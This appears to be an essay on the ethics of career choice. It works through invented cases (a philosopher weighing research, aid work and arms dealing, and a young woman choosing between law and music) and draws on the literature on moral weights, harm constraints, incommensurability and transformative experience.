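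By choosing research over aid work, Maya gains 4 personal points and loses 5 moral ones, so research comes out ahead only if a personal point weighs more than 1.25 times as much as a moral one. By choosing arms dealing over research, she would gain 2 personal points and lose 12 moral ones, so arms dealing would come out ahead only if a personal point weighed more than six times as much as a moral one.

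### Why many people add a rule against harm

Giving morality a weight higher than 0.1 doesn't fully solve the problem, because a large enough salary would still make it permissible to arm a warlord. At a weight of 0.3, arms dealing is wrong in the example, but it would become permissible if the pay and excitement raised its personal score from 10 to 14, because its total would then be 6.8, compared with 6.2 for research.

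Whether Maya may deal in arms could also depend on her other offers. At a weight of 0.2, arms dealing scores 6.0 in total, research 6.8 and aid work 4.6. She may not deal in arms while she has the research offer, because research scores higher. If the university withdraws that offer, the only alternative is aid work, which scores lower, so arms dealing becomes permissible. But losing a research post surely can't make it permissible to sell weapons to warlords.

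Dorsey raises a similar objection to the standard account of supererogatory acts, which are acts that go beyond duty. He argues that on this account, a person could be morally justified in extorting money from someone for her own benefit. If self-interest can excuse us from helping other people, we need to explain why it cannot also excuse harming them.

Many people therefore add a constraint against harm and apply it before any weighing. Maya would first rule out any career that seriously wrongs others, whatever it pays, and then compare the rest. With arms dealing ruled out, she may choose either research or aid work at any weight below 4/9. The constraint also explains why George, the chemist, could object to weapons research without calculating what his family would gain.

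Portmore includes the constraint in the moral ranking instead. In one version he describes, harm done by breaking a constraint counts 500 times as much as other harm. If all of arms dealing's −10 is harm of this kind, its moral score becomes −5,000, and it beats research in total only if *w* is below 1/2,502. A person still may not kill one innocent person to stop two others from killing, but she might be allowed to do so to prevent a vast number of killings.

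This flexibility is useful in emergencies, when an absolute rule can require someone to stand by while a disaster happens. It is less useful for choosing a career, because very few people will ever need to sell arms to prevent a catastrophe, and many more could convince themselves that they do. An ordinary job-seeker would do better to treat the constraint as close to absolute. She would still have to decide which jobs it rules out, which is hard for work such as designing tax schemes, where the harm is indirect and spread over many people.

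In *The dualism of practical reason*, Crisp (1996) thinks that reasons come from both self-interest and morality, and suggests that we avoid the language of moral requirement. Maya could then say that she has far more reason to refuse the arms job than to take it, without calling the job forbidden. But if a constraint is more than a very strong reason, this account leaves out what people mean when they say that no salary could make such a job acceptable.

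### Where the weights come from

So far, Maya has no way to tell whether *w* should be 0.3 or 0.5, and the number means little without a scale. If she doubled all the personal scores by marking them out of 20 instead of 10, the boundary between research and aid work would move from 4/9 to 8/13, even though the jobs were the same. She needs to know how large a benefit to others would justify a given loss to herself.

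Her preferences cannot settle this because, as Chang notes following Parfit, what someone most strongly prefers may differ from what they have most reason to do. The copywriters' prices had the same limitation.

Circumstances help, but Chang argues that they are not enough either. Suppose your mother sends you $50, which could save two children from starvation or buy you an excellent dinner. You have a stronger reason to buy the dinner if you are in hospital, eating mashed peas and recovering from a painful illness, than if you are comfortable at home. But the effect of a circumstance depends on what matters in the choice. A victim's distance, for example, may weaken your reason to help if you are asking what duty requires, but strengthen it if you are asking what would be most saintly.

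Chang concludes that the competing values are parts of a more comprehensive value, which determines how much weight each one has. When a philosophy department compares an original candidate with one who knows more history, the value of philosophical talent determines how much originality and historical knowledge each count. She thinks a similar value includes both helping strangers and pursuing one's own work. It has no name, but she points out that people recognised sexual harassment as bad before they had a term for it.

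This might explain how there could be a right answer, but it does little to help Maya find it. Philosophers have long experience of judging talent and can correct one another's mistakes, but nobody has comparable experience of a nameless value. Two people who disagree about Maya's choice might each claim that the nameless value supports them. Chang does not expect people to consult it when they deliberate. Others reject the nameless value and hold that particular values simply have the relative weights they do. Their view avoids the mystery but leaves the weights unexplained.

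Maya can still narrow the range by comparing her choice with easier ones. Suppose she is sure that a colleague ought to give up a year of enjoyable research if this would save ten lives. If the aid job would save ten lives a year, she should apply the same standard to herself or explain how her situation differs. She may also be sure that nobody has to give up a whole career to spare strangers a few headaches. Such judgements rule out weights she would never accept in anyone else's case, though they don't produce an exact number.

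If she remains uncertain, a compromise may be the wisest choice. Portmore describes Carmine, who has to rescue 100 miners trapped in one of two shafts. Closing one floodgate will save them all if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second, and closing another will do the reverse. Closing a third will save 90 wherever they are. Carmine thinks the two shafts are equally likely, so she should close the third gate, even though she knows one of the others would save more.

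A realistic job at the poverty institute might be like the third gate. Suppose it scores 5 morally and 7 personally, and Maya thinks that *w* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8:

| Career | Total if *w* is 0.2 | Total if *w* is 0.8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 6.8 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Aid work | 4.6 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Institute | 6.6 | 5.4 | 6.0 |

The institute is never the best option, but it is the safest. Someone unsure how much morality should count therefore has a reason to look for work that is good in both ways, before deciding which kind of good to sacrifice. (The averages assume that a point means the same thing whichever weight is correct, and Portmore grants that a similar assumption about comparing moral theories is controversial.)

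### What her own commitments add

By the time she finishes her doctorate, Maya has organised years of her life around philosophy. Lange argues this gives her an additional reason to continue. He borrows from G. A. Cohen, who thought people have reason to preserve valuable things even when they could replace them with better ones. Someone who has used the same fountain pen for 15 years may reasonably keep it because of its place in his life, even though a new one would write better. Lange thinks careers can have this kind of value too, and calls his view career conservatism.

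In the invented example, one could represent Maya's commitment by raising the personal score of research from 8 to 10. Research would then outscore aid work at any weight below 6/11, or about 0.55, instead of 4/9. This could count her commitment twice, since the original 8 may already reflect how much she cares about philosophy.

She should also avoid confusing commitment with sunk cost. The six years she may have spent on her doctorate are gone whichever job she takes, and they do not by themselves make another forty years of philosophy worthwhile. Lange's argument works only if those years have given philosophy a special value for her. He thinks such value grows over time, so it is greater for a senior professor than for a first-year student. He also accepts that this value can justify changing careers slowly, but not refusing to change at all.

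Betzler (2025), in *Accounting for the Normative Force of Project-Dependent Reasons*, describes reasons that a person has because she has taken up a project, such as a career or a cause, and values it for its own sake. These are reasons to do certain things repeatedly and to feel certain emotions. A novelist has reason to write, to be proud of a good book and to be disappointed by a bad one, but other people don't have these reasons just because she does.

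Samuel Scheffler argued that people may ignore the reasons their projects give them, because a project, unlike a friend, cannot be wronged. Betzler agrees that abandoning a project need not be morally wrong, but thinks we can still criticise someone who drops one as if it had never mattered. Part of valuing a project is continuing to respond to it. The project has also given that person's life meaning, which they may not find elsewhere, and has become part of how they understand themselves.

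This supports Maya's reluctance to leave philosophy more than it supports taking the research post. Betzler thinks project-dependent reasons can survive when circumstances force someone to give up a project. A novelist who has to earn a living may have reason to regret stopping, to make notes and to hope to return. While working for the aid organisation, Maya could respond to her reasons in the same way, by reading philosophy in the evenings and writing when she had time.

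Maya's commitments may also favour the aid job. A reader of Lange's essay objected that becoming a good moral agent is as much a project as becoming a philosopher, so career conservatism applies equally to both. *Personal ideals and the ideal of rational agency* (Buss, 2022) offers some support. Buss lists being a good enough philosopher, daughter, citizen and person among her own ideals, and argues that holding an ideal makes people see some acts as required. Someone committed to being a good enough daughter will think her mother's illness requires her to make a real effort to help. If Maya has been equally committed to helping the poor, she may feel that turning down the aid job would betray part of who she is.

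Buss adds that someone whose ideal is to be a good enough hit woman could be profoundly mistaken about the reasons that ideal seems to give her. Commitment alone therefore doesn't make a career worth continuing. An arms dealer who has loved his work for twenty years may find it painful to stop, but his devotion doesn't help the people his weapons kill.

Dorsey makes the boldest claim for commitments. He thinks everyone starts out permitted to live exactly as morality demands, but that people strengthen some of their non-moral reasons by voluntarily taking on projects and relationships. They may then have to act against a moral requirement, all things considered. His argument depends on a strictly impartial view of morality, on which a man has no more moral reason to rescue his wife than to rescue a stranger with an equal interest in being rescued. Portmore rejects this view because he thinks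 commitments to a spouse create moral reasons too.

Dorsey's claim is more plausible for a marriage than for a career. A husband's commitment matters partly because his wife relies on it, while few people yet rely on Maya to do philosophy. If devotion to her work could by itself make it a mistake to help the poor, she could weaken their claim on her by caring more about something else. Her commitment can reasonably tip a close decision, but it has to be weighed against what the poor would lose. She has a doctorate but no post yet, so she has less to give up than a 55-year-old professor, and she has many more working years to offer.

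## The choice between law and music

Maya's calculation assumed that one job would turn out to be better once she knew how much each consideration should count. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an example in which this may be false. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Both would be good lives that wronged nobody, yet neither seems better than the other.

Suppose Leah, who is 22, has places at a law school and a conservatoire. Law would give her security, and music would give her work she finds absorbing. Even if neither career is better, it may not follow that they are equally good and that she might as well toss a coin.

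### Why the careers are not equal

The small-improvement argument is meant to show that this conclusion is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) gives its general form, which applies to Leah as follows:

1. Neither law nor music is the better career for her.
2. A legal career that paid £2,000 a year more would be better than the original legal career.
3. The better-paid legal career would still not be better than music.
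4. If law and music were equally good, anything better than law would also be better than music.
5. So law and music are not equally good.

The fourth step holds for weights. If two bags balance on a scale, adding a coin to one will tip it. But few people torn between law and music would find that an extra £2,000 on one side settled the matter, so the careers do not seem to balance in this way.

But Leah might not know which career is better. Someone who can't tell which of two distant hills is higher still couldn't tell after learning that a walker had left a stone on one of them, even though one hill is in fact higher. The philosopher Donald Regan similarly held that, of any two things, either one is better or they are exactly equal in value.

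Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, replies with the example of choosing between lemon sorbet and apple pie. You taste both and find neither tastier. Whipped cream improves the pie, but you still don't find it tastier than the sorbet. You are the authority on what tastes good to you now, so there seems to be no hidden fact to discover. This is a good reply for desserts, but Leah doesn't know some important things, such as whether an orchestra would hire her. She should find out what she can before deciding that the careers cannot be ranked.

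### Incommensurable, on a par, or vague

Raz called such options incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal either. Other philosophers use the word to mean only that things have no common unit of measurement. No unit measures both the side and the diagonal of a square in whole numbers, but the diagonal is still longer. Raz's claim is stronger, because he thinks the two careers cannot be compared at all.

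Chang thinks the two careers can be compared. She argues that there is a fourth possibility besides "better", "worse" and "equally good", which she calls parity. Two careers are on a par when they are similar in overall value but differ so much in kind that neither is better and they are not equal.

Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, but its argument also applies to careers. If Leah's musical career were so bad that she played to empty halls and could not pay her rent, law would clearly be better, so the two would be comparable. That musical career could then be improved a little at a time until it became the one she actually expects. Chang thinks no single small improvement could make comparable careers incomparable, so law must also be comparable with the good musical career. Critics question this step because similar reasoning fails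 for a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn the heap into something else, but removing enough grains does.

John Broome defends a third explanation in Andersson and Herlitz's collection *Value Incommensurability* (2022). He thinks "better" is vague in the same way as "redder". Some colours are definitely redder than a reddish orange, some definitely are not, and some are borderline. We could make "redder" precise by drawing a line anywhere in the borderline area. Similarly, law is better than music on some acceptable ways of making "better" precise, and worse on others. A pay rise of £2,000 may not be enough to move law out of the borderline area.

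Chang objects in the same collection that we can settle whether a balding man is bald by deciding how to use the word, but declaring investment banking a better career than interior design leaves the question open. This is a strong objection to treating Leah's problem as merely verbal. But Broome does not think that vague cases are unimportant. The unsettled question may be how much security should count against absorbing work, which matters a great deal to Leah.

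### Is the choice arbitrary?

On Raz's view, Leah may choose either career, because reason rules out the worse options and leaves her will to choose among the rest. She will have a good reason for either choice. If she picks music, she can say that she loves playing, and nobody can reply that law would have been better. But she will have no reason for choosing music *rather than* law. Regan thought this would make her decision unintelligible even to herself, more like something that happened to her than something she did. His claim seems too strong, since people often explain a choice by saying what attracted them, without claiming that it was better than every alternative.

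Chang agrees that Leah's existing reasons do not favour either career, but thinks she can create a new reason. Leah could reasonably toss a coin if the careers were equally good, but Chang thinks she should not if they are on a par. She can instead commit to something one career offers, such as the excitement of performing. That excitement then becomes a stronger reason for her, and may make music the career she has most reason to choose. Someone else in her position could commit to financial security and have most reason to choose law.

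Unlike a promise, this kind of commitment does not need anyone else's acceptance, and the person who made it can withdraw it. Leah can also drift, which means taking a path without putting herself behind anything it offers, perhaps because it is easy or will please her parents. Chang remarks that "law schools are populated with drifters," but she does not call drifting irrational.

On this account, Leah cannot make a worse career better by committing to it, because priority goes to reasons that do not depend on her will. In *What Makes Work Meaningful?*, Mortimer applies this idea to work and concludes that committing to something unethical does not make it the right thing to do.

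One of Chang's arguments for this power is that people sensibly go on deliberating after they have concluded that neither option is better. If they cannot be looking for the better option, perhaps they are creating reasons. Elson's simpler explanation, in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, is that people deliberate for longer when more is at stake, whether or not the options can be ranked. He kept comparing travel insurance policies after he had found the one that seemed best, because a mistake would have been expensive. But it would be silly to agonise over two bunches of bananas, one riper and one bigger, even if neither was better.

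Another problem is that if Leah has no more reason to commit to performing than to security, her commitment looks as arbitrary as simply picking a career. But once she has committed to music, she has a reason to practise on days when law looks attractive, which a coin toss would not have given her.

Suppose someone turns down a law firm offering £50,000 to join an orchestra, then leaves the orchestra a month later for a similar firm offering £45,000. Neither decision seems wrong by itself, but she has ended up with a worse job than one she refused. If the options are incommensurable in Raz's sense, it is hard to say where she went wrong. On Broome's account, she must have made a mistake, because however we make "better" precise, either the £50,000 job was better than the orchestra or the orchestra was better than the £45,000 job. There may be no answer as to which decision was the mistake.

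The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another response, that a career succeeds only if the person stays with it for some time. Someone who keeps switching gets little of what made either career worth choosing. Leah may still change her mind. If a year in the orchestra teaches her that she hates touring, she has learned something she could not take into account when she refused the law firm.

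### A career that changes what she values

L. A. Paul raised a different problem in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. Some experiences teach us what something is like in a way no description could, and also change what we care about. Her examples include having a child and becoming a vampire. A career can have the same effect. Leah does not know what ten years as a lawyer would be like, and they may change her values.

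Suppose that if Leah became a lawyer, she would come to love winning cases and think an orchestral player's life narrow, but if she became a musician, she would come to think a lawyer's life dull. She would then prefer whichever career she had chosen. She cannot settle the choice by her present preferences, because she might not have them for most of her working life, or by her future preferences, because they depend on what she chooses now.

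For the same reason, she should be careful with what contented lawyers tell her. Mortimer points out that joining a profession often leads people to see it as more meaningful. He cites evidence that workers in stigmatised occupations tend to develop considerable pride in their work. Their pride may be justified, but it would probably have developed even if it were not.

Paul proposes that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover what their new life and preferences would be. Leah could choose music because she wants to find out who she would become as a musician. This test may suit an adventurous person, but it gives no guidance to someone equally curious about both lives.

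A common reply is that Leah can estimate how a career will go without knowing what it feels like. She can find out how many conservatoire graduates earn a living from music and why lawyers leave the profession. People who have tried both careers would be especially useful to ask. This evidence reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because Leah may not resemble the people she asks, and she still has to decide whose standards to use in judging their lives.

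The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes giving weight to the values of both our present and future selves. Leah could give some weight to the values she might hold as a lawyer without letting them decide everything. She would have to choose the weights, and there may be no single correct set. Agnes Callard stresses that people can also work towards values they have only begun to grasp. A student might take a music class because she senses there is more to love in music than she can yet hear. She has a reason to continue, even though she cannot fully state it.

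People can also change their preferences to avoid acting on a good reason. Elson argues that someone who ought to stop smoking should not dwell on the horrors of withdrawal in order to lose the will to stop. Likewise, if law were clearly the better choice because people needed Leah's help, she should not try to care less about them so that she could feel at ease choosing music.

### When the lawyer would defend poor tenants

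So far, nobody besides Leah has had much at stake. Now suppose that as a lawyer she would work at a law centre, defending poor tenants against eviction. She would save some families' homes that nobody else would have saved. This is a moral reason to choose law, but it may not be enough to make law the better career. If she would save only one family's home in her whole working life, she might still be unable to rank law and music.

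A moral reason plainly bears on her choice, so it is not morally indifferent. Even a choice between options that cannot be ranked morally need not be morally indifferent. In an example of Mortimer's, a worker chooses between jobs at a disability rights group and a charity that provides mosquito nets. Neither job is morally better than the other, but moral reasons support both, so the worker's decision is unlike choosing a flavour of ice cream.

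If two shops are identical in every respect that matters, and one starts to pay its suppliers a little sooner, an accountant choosing between them has a decisive reason to prefer it. But if the mosquito-net charity finds the money for ten more nets, the worker's choice may be as hard as before, because the reasons on each side were already strong and very different.

How many homes would Leah have to save before the moral reason became decisive? An invented calculation shows how to approach the question without pretending to know exact weights. She scores music 9 for absorbing work and 3 for security, and law 5 and 8. Let *s* be the weight of security, so that absorbing work has a weight of 1 − *s*. If she would save *n* families' homes a year, and each counts for *k* points, law's lead over music is

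(5 + 3*s*) − (9 − 6*s*) + *kn* = 9*s* − 4 + *kn*.

Suppose she thinks any value of *s* from 0.35 to 0.55 is reasonable, and any value of *k* from 0.02 to 0.10. She can then calculate law's lead with the weights least and most favourable to it:

| Homes saved each year | Law's lead, least favourable weights | Law's lead, most favourable weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.85 | 0.95 | No ranking |
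| 10 | −0.65 | 1.95 | No ranking |
| 42 | −0.01 | 5.15 | No ranking |
| 43 | 0.01 | 5.25 | Law is better |
| 100 | 1.15 | 10.95 | Law is better |

At 43 or more homes a year, law is better on every set of weights that Leah considers reasonable, so she could no longer defend music by saying that the two careers cannot be ranked. Choosing music would also be wrong on Portmore's test, because law would be better both morally and overall. Pummer might still permit it because the two careers differ so much.

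The threshold of 43 homes is approximate because it depends on *s*. If Leah allowed *s* to be as low as 0.34, she would need 48 homes. The calculation also suits Broome's view better than Raz's or Chang's, since Raz and Chang doubt that we can measure such different goods on the same scale. But they too can accept that a large enough moral difference would make law better.

Broome holds that permissibility comes in degrees, so choosing music becomes less permissible as the number of homes rises, even while neither career is definitely better. He thinks rival views have difficulty explaining this because they treat all such cases alike. A defender of parity could reply that the tenants' claim on Leah gets stronger with each home, although the overall comparison stays the same. On both views, forty homes should weigh more heavily with her than four.

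Leah might also help the tenants outside her job, as Nadia the accountant could help a food bank. Tenenbaum (2024), in *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, discusses the idea that we must make other people's well-being one of our most important ends, but may choose how to pursue it. As a clarinettist, Leah could raise money for the law centre. If her concerts paid for another lawyer who saved 30 homes a year, only the homes Leah would save beyond those 30 would count in favour of law.

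### Choosing while the weights are unsettled

Leah can start by dropping any option that is worse than another in some respect and better in none. If a commercial law firm offers less pay, duller work and less benefit to others than the law centre, she can refuse it without knowing how much each of these matters. The economist Amartya Sen argued that a choice is justified if no alternative is better, even if some alternatives cannot be ranked against it. By this rule, she can reject the firm and still choose between music and the law centre.

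She should hesitate to use a stricter rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, Isaac Levi would also reject an option that is not best in any relevant respect. Suppose Leah could teach music in a school, and scores this 7.5 for absorbing work and 6 for security. Leaving the tenants aside, teaching is second to music in one respect and second to law in the other, so Levi's rule excludes it. But its total is higher than both of theirs at every weight from 0.35 to 0.55:

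| Weight of security | Music | Law | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 6.90 | 6.05 | 6.98 |
| 0.45 | 6.30 | 6.35 | 6.83 |
| 0.55 | 5.70 | 6.65 | 6.68 |

Leah should therefore look for compromises before concluding that she must choose between two extremes. She can also use a range of weights to see which disagreements matter. She needs to think further about a weight only if changing it within its range changes which option wins.

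Trying the work may narrow the range. The philosopher Elijah Millgram argues that people can learn from experience what matters and how much. Leah might learn from a summer at the law centre that she minds paperwork less than she expected, or that keeping one family in its home matters more to her than a good concert. She could also correct ideas about legal work that she got from television, though a few weeks cannot show her how ten years would change her.

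She can also favour a choice that she could later undo. Suppose she scores music at 9 if it goes well and 4 if it goes badly, with both equally likely, and law at a certain 6.5. If she can never switch, music averages 6.5, the same as law. If she could move to law after a bad start in music, losing one point for the delay, the bad outcome would score 5.5 instead of 4, and music would average 7.25. This favours trying music first, because law schools admit people in their thirties, but a clarinettist who stops practising for several years may never regain her standard.

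An easy exit can weaken Leah's commitment, and a musician who applies for law jobs after every bad audition will not learn much about a musical career. She could give music three years and write down beforehand what would count as success. If her values change in the meantime, she will at least be able to notice.

Other people may also lose out if she keeps her options open. If she would save 20 homes a year at the law centre and nobody else would take the post, 60 families would lose homes she could have saved while she spent three years finding out whether she can succeed as a musician. She might do better to start at the law centre and practise the clarinet every evening, so that the tenants have a lawyer and a music career remains possible.
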